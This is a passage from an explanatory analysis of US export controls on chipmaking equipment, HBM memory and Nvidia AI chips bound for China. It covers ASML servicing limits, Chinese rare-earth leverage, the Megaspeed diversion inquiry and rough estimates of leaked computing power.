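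The trade data support the complaint. After the US imposed controls in 2022, equipment exports to China from other countries rose by about two-thirds, and those from the EU more than doubled. Sefcovic's claim that there is "no leakage" from Europe can also be true, if he means that European companies obey European rules. SMIC, for example, makes its 7-nanometer chips with machines that ASML sold legally.

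The data can't show whether coercion would produce better controls than negotiation. A reluctant government can license generously, inspect rarely and decline to share what it learns. To guard against this, the House text would let the United States reimpose its own controls if an ally weakens its licensing. But American officials would still depend on Dutch officials for most of their information about ASML's shipments, and Dutch officials who resent being coerced are unlikely to share it more readily.

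### Why servicing could matter more than new machines

Unlike a sales ban, a restriction on servicing affects the immersion machines already in Chinese factories.

As an illustration, suppose that China has 180 immersion machines in use, and that without ASML's help each one produces a fifth less because of longer repairs and more rejected wafers. The loss equals

180 × 0.2 = 36 machines,

or about 80 percent of a year's imports. The fifth is invented, and the real loss would start small and grow as spare parts ran out.

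The House text defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and even advice on how to adjust a process. Losing that advice would especially hurt a chipmaker that relies on multipatterning, because it needs the best alignment its scanners can deliver.

In the version reported in December, negotiators replaced the outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get a US license. The House texts call for a presumption of denial on equipment sales and would have officials certify that servicing applications face "the same standard". If the final law treats applications that way, the license requirement could still amount to a ban.

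A license system that approves some requests would let Washington allow routine repairs while refusing upgrades, and tighten or loosen the rules in response to what China does. ASML's engineers would also keep visiting the factories, so the company and the Dutch government would know more about which machines are running and where. A complete withdrawal would end those visits and create a captive market for Chinese repair firms and parts makers.

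### How China might retaliate

In July the Chinese government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China's strongest leverage is its dominance in refining rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced export controls that would have covered foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign products with American content. China suspended the controls the following month as part of a trade truce in which the US also suspended the Affiliates Rule.

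That suspension runs until January 10, 2027. If the defense bill passes in December, the MATCH Act would become law just before the US has to decide whether to extend the suspension again. Beijing could treat the new law as a breach.

Rare earths give China leverage because they meet much of the concentration condition. There are few suppliers, and one government controls most of them. But other countries can build mines and refineries, and most of the work is better understood than EUV. China also faces the erosion problem, because each threat gives its customers a reason to invest elsewhere. Those investments would do little in the short run to protect a company like ASML, whose machines contain rare-earth magnets and which could lose Chinese sales and Chinese materials in the same year. This makes Dutch opposition to the bill easier to understand, since a Dutch company could bear much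 of the retaliation for a control imposed by Washington.

### What is established about diverted Nvidia chips

The scandal at Nvidia centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Investigators are examining whether some of those chips went to China. Revell and colleagues reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid the investigation, although some later reports still call him chief executive. A resignation would not be a finding against him or the company.

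On December 1, Huang gave two House committees an 11-hour closed-door interview. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in his prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the interview, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, contrary to his earlier public denials (Gioino, 2026). Two days later, at a televised Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, as Faisal reports.

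The public record so far supports some claims much better than others.

| Claim | Where it stands in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some Nvidia chips have reached China through smuggling | Huang acknowledged it |
| Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 | In the government's own timeline |
| Nvidia blocked further sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Nvidia's statement |
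| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under investigation; Huang said he knew of no diversion by the company |
| Nvidia sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them | Huang denies it |
| Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, spied for China | A suspicion of US officials; she is not related to Jensen Huang |

The government's conduct is also in question. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning, and that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Scott has ordered Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick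 for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

If the US government suspected Megaspeed and didn't tell Nvidia, the case is partly a failure of the agency that enforces the controls. This would weaken an assumption behind the second part of the concentration condition, that a government with authority over a supplier will use that authority. The Commerce Department had undisputed authority over Nvidia, had begun asking for sales records by May 2025, and could have sent the formal letter with very little effort.

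### How many chips

The Megaspeed inquiry has not produced a reliable count of chips. The House committee's Republican majority reported that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they had brought in, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling. IDC's count of Nvidia cards shipped in China doesn't help much either, because it probably includes many weaker cards that were legal to sell.

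A simple calculation shows why even a small leak matters. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips this year, worth 3.9 H100s each on average. If 1 percent of them reached China illegally, the total would be

59,000 × 3.9 ≈ 230,000 H100-equivalents,

or about a quarter of everything Huawei makes in 2026. Nvidia would hardly notice a 1 percent difference in its sales. Such a leak matters mainly to a government that wants an absolute limit.

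Like the licensed H200s, diverted chips weaken the HBM control. Each Blackwell chip carries eight stacks of HBM, so 59,000 chips would bring about 470,000 stacks into China, all newer than any Chinese company can make. That is almost half the number of stacks Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers this year.

### Chips that stay abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. This was mostly legal for a long time because the older rules concerned where the hardware went. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now requires a license above roughly 750 H100s, and the AI Overwatch Act would write remote-access restrictions into law.

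The limit is strict by the standards of frontier training. Running at 30 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need about seven years to perform 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ / (750 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁸ seconds

Smaller models and everyday use by customers need much less, so the rule leaves room for ordinary business.

How much computing power Chinese companies rent is even harder to measure than smuggling, because rentals don't appear in trade statistics and cloud contracts are private. Any comparison of Chinese and American computing power that counts only chips inside China will therefore underestimate China's.

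However, rented chips are an easier problem for a government to fix than chips already running in Chinese servers, which nobody can recall. A government can trace a data center through its owner, address or electricity bill. Owners usually want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, which gives them a reason to comply, and they can end a rental contract if the rules change. The new rule relies on what exporters know about their customers, so its success depends on how thoroughly they check, and the questions about Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed are not encouraging.

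On November 30, Nvidia announced that it will require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The Chip Security Act would make some form of monitoring a legal requirement. Such software should make it easier to notice that a large cluster has gone missing, but someone would still have to act on the warning.

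### Machines, memory and chips compared

The three stages differ enormously in how many objects a government has to watch.

| | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | HBM stacks | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 sold in 2025; 314 in operation | About 130 sold a year | China alone bought about 13 million before the control | 5.9 million from Nvidia in 2026 |
| Who holds them | A few chipmakers, none in China | Many chip factories, including Chinese ones | Three makers, then packaging firms, distributors and chip designers | Cloud companies, resellers and other buyers around the world |
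| Ease of checking | High: each weighs 180 tons and needs ASML's engineers | High while ASML still services them | Low for loose stacks | Low for single chips, better for whole data centers |

Nvidia makes more than 120,000 chips for every EUV machine ASML sells. That ratio slightly overstates how much harder chips are to track, because they usually travel and work in groups. If all of Nvidia's output went into 72-chip racks, inspectors would have to follow about 82,000 racks instead of 5.9 million chips. That is still a large number, spread across far more places than ASML's machines. Memory nominally falls between the two, with only three main makers, but a loose stack is hard to track because it is small and has no software of its own to report its location.

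A mistake also costs more at the machine stage. By the earlier estimates for SMIC, one modern immersion scanner can make about 166,000 exposures a month, enough for some 4,150 wafers at 40 exposures each. With 25 Ascend 950s per wafer and a quarter lost in packaging, that comes to

4,150 × 25 × 0.75 ≈ 78,000 chips a month,

or about 39,000 H100-equivalents, provided that Huawei has the memory and the other tools. A smuggler would have to bring in nearly 16,000 Blackwell chips every month to supply as much.
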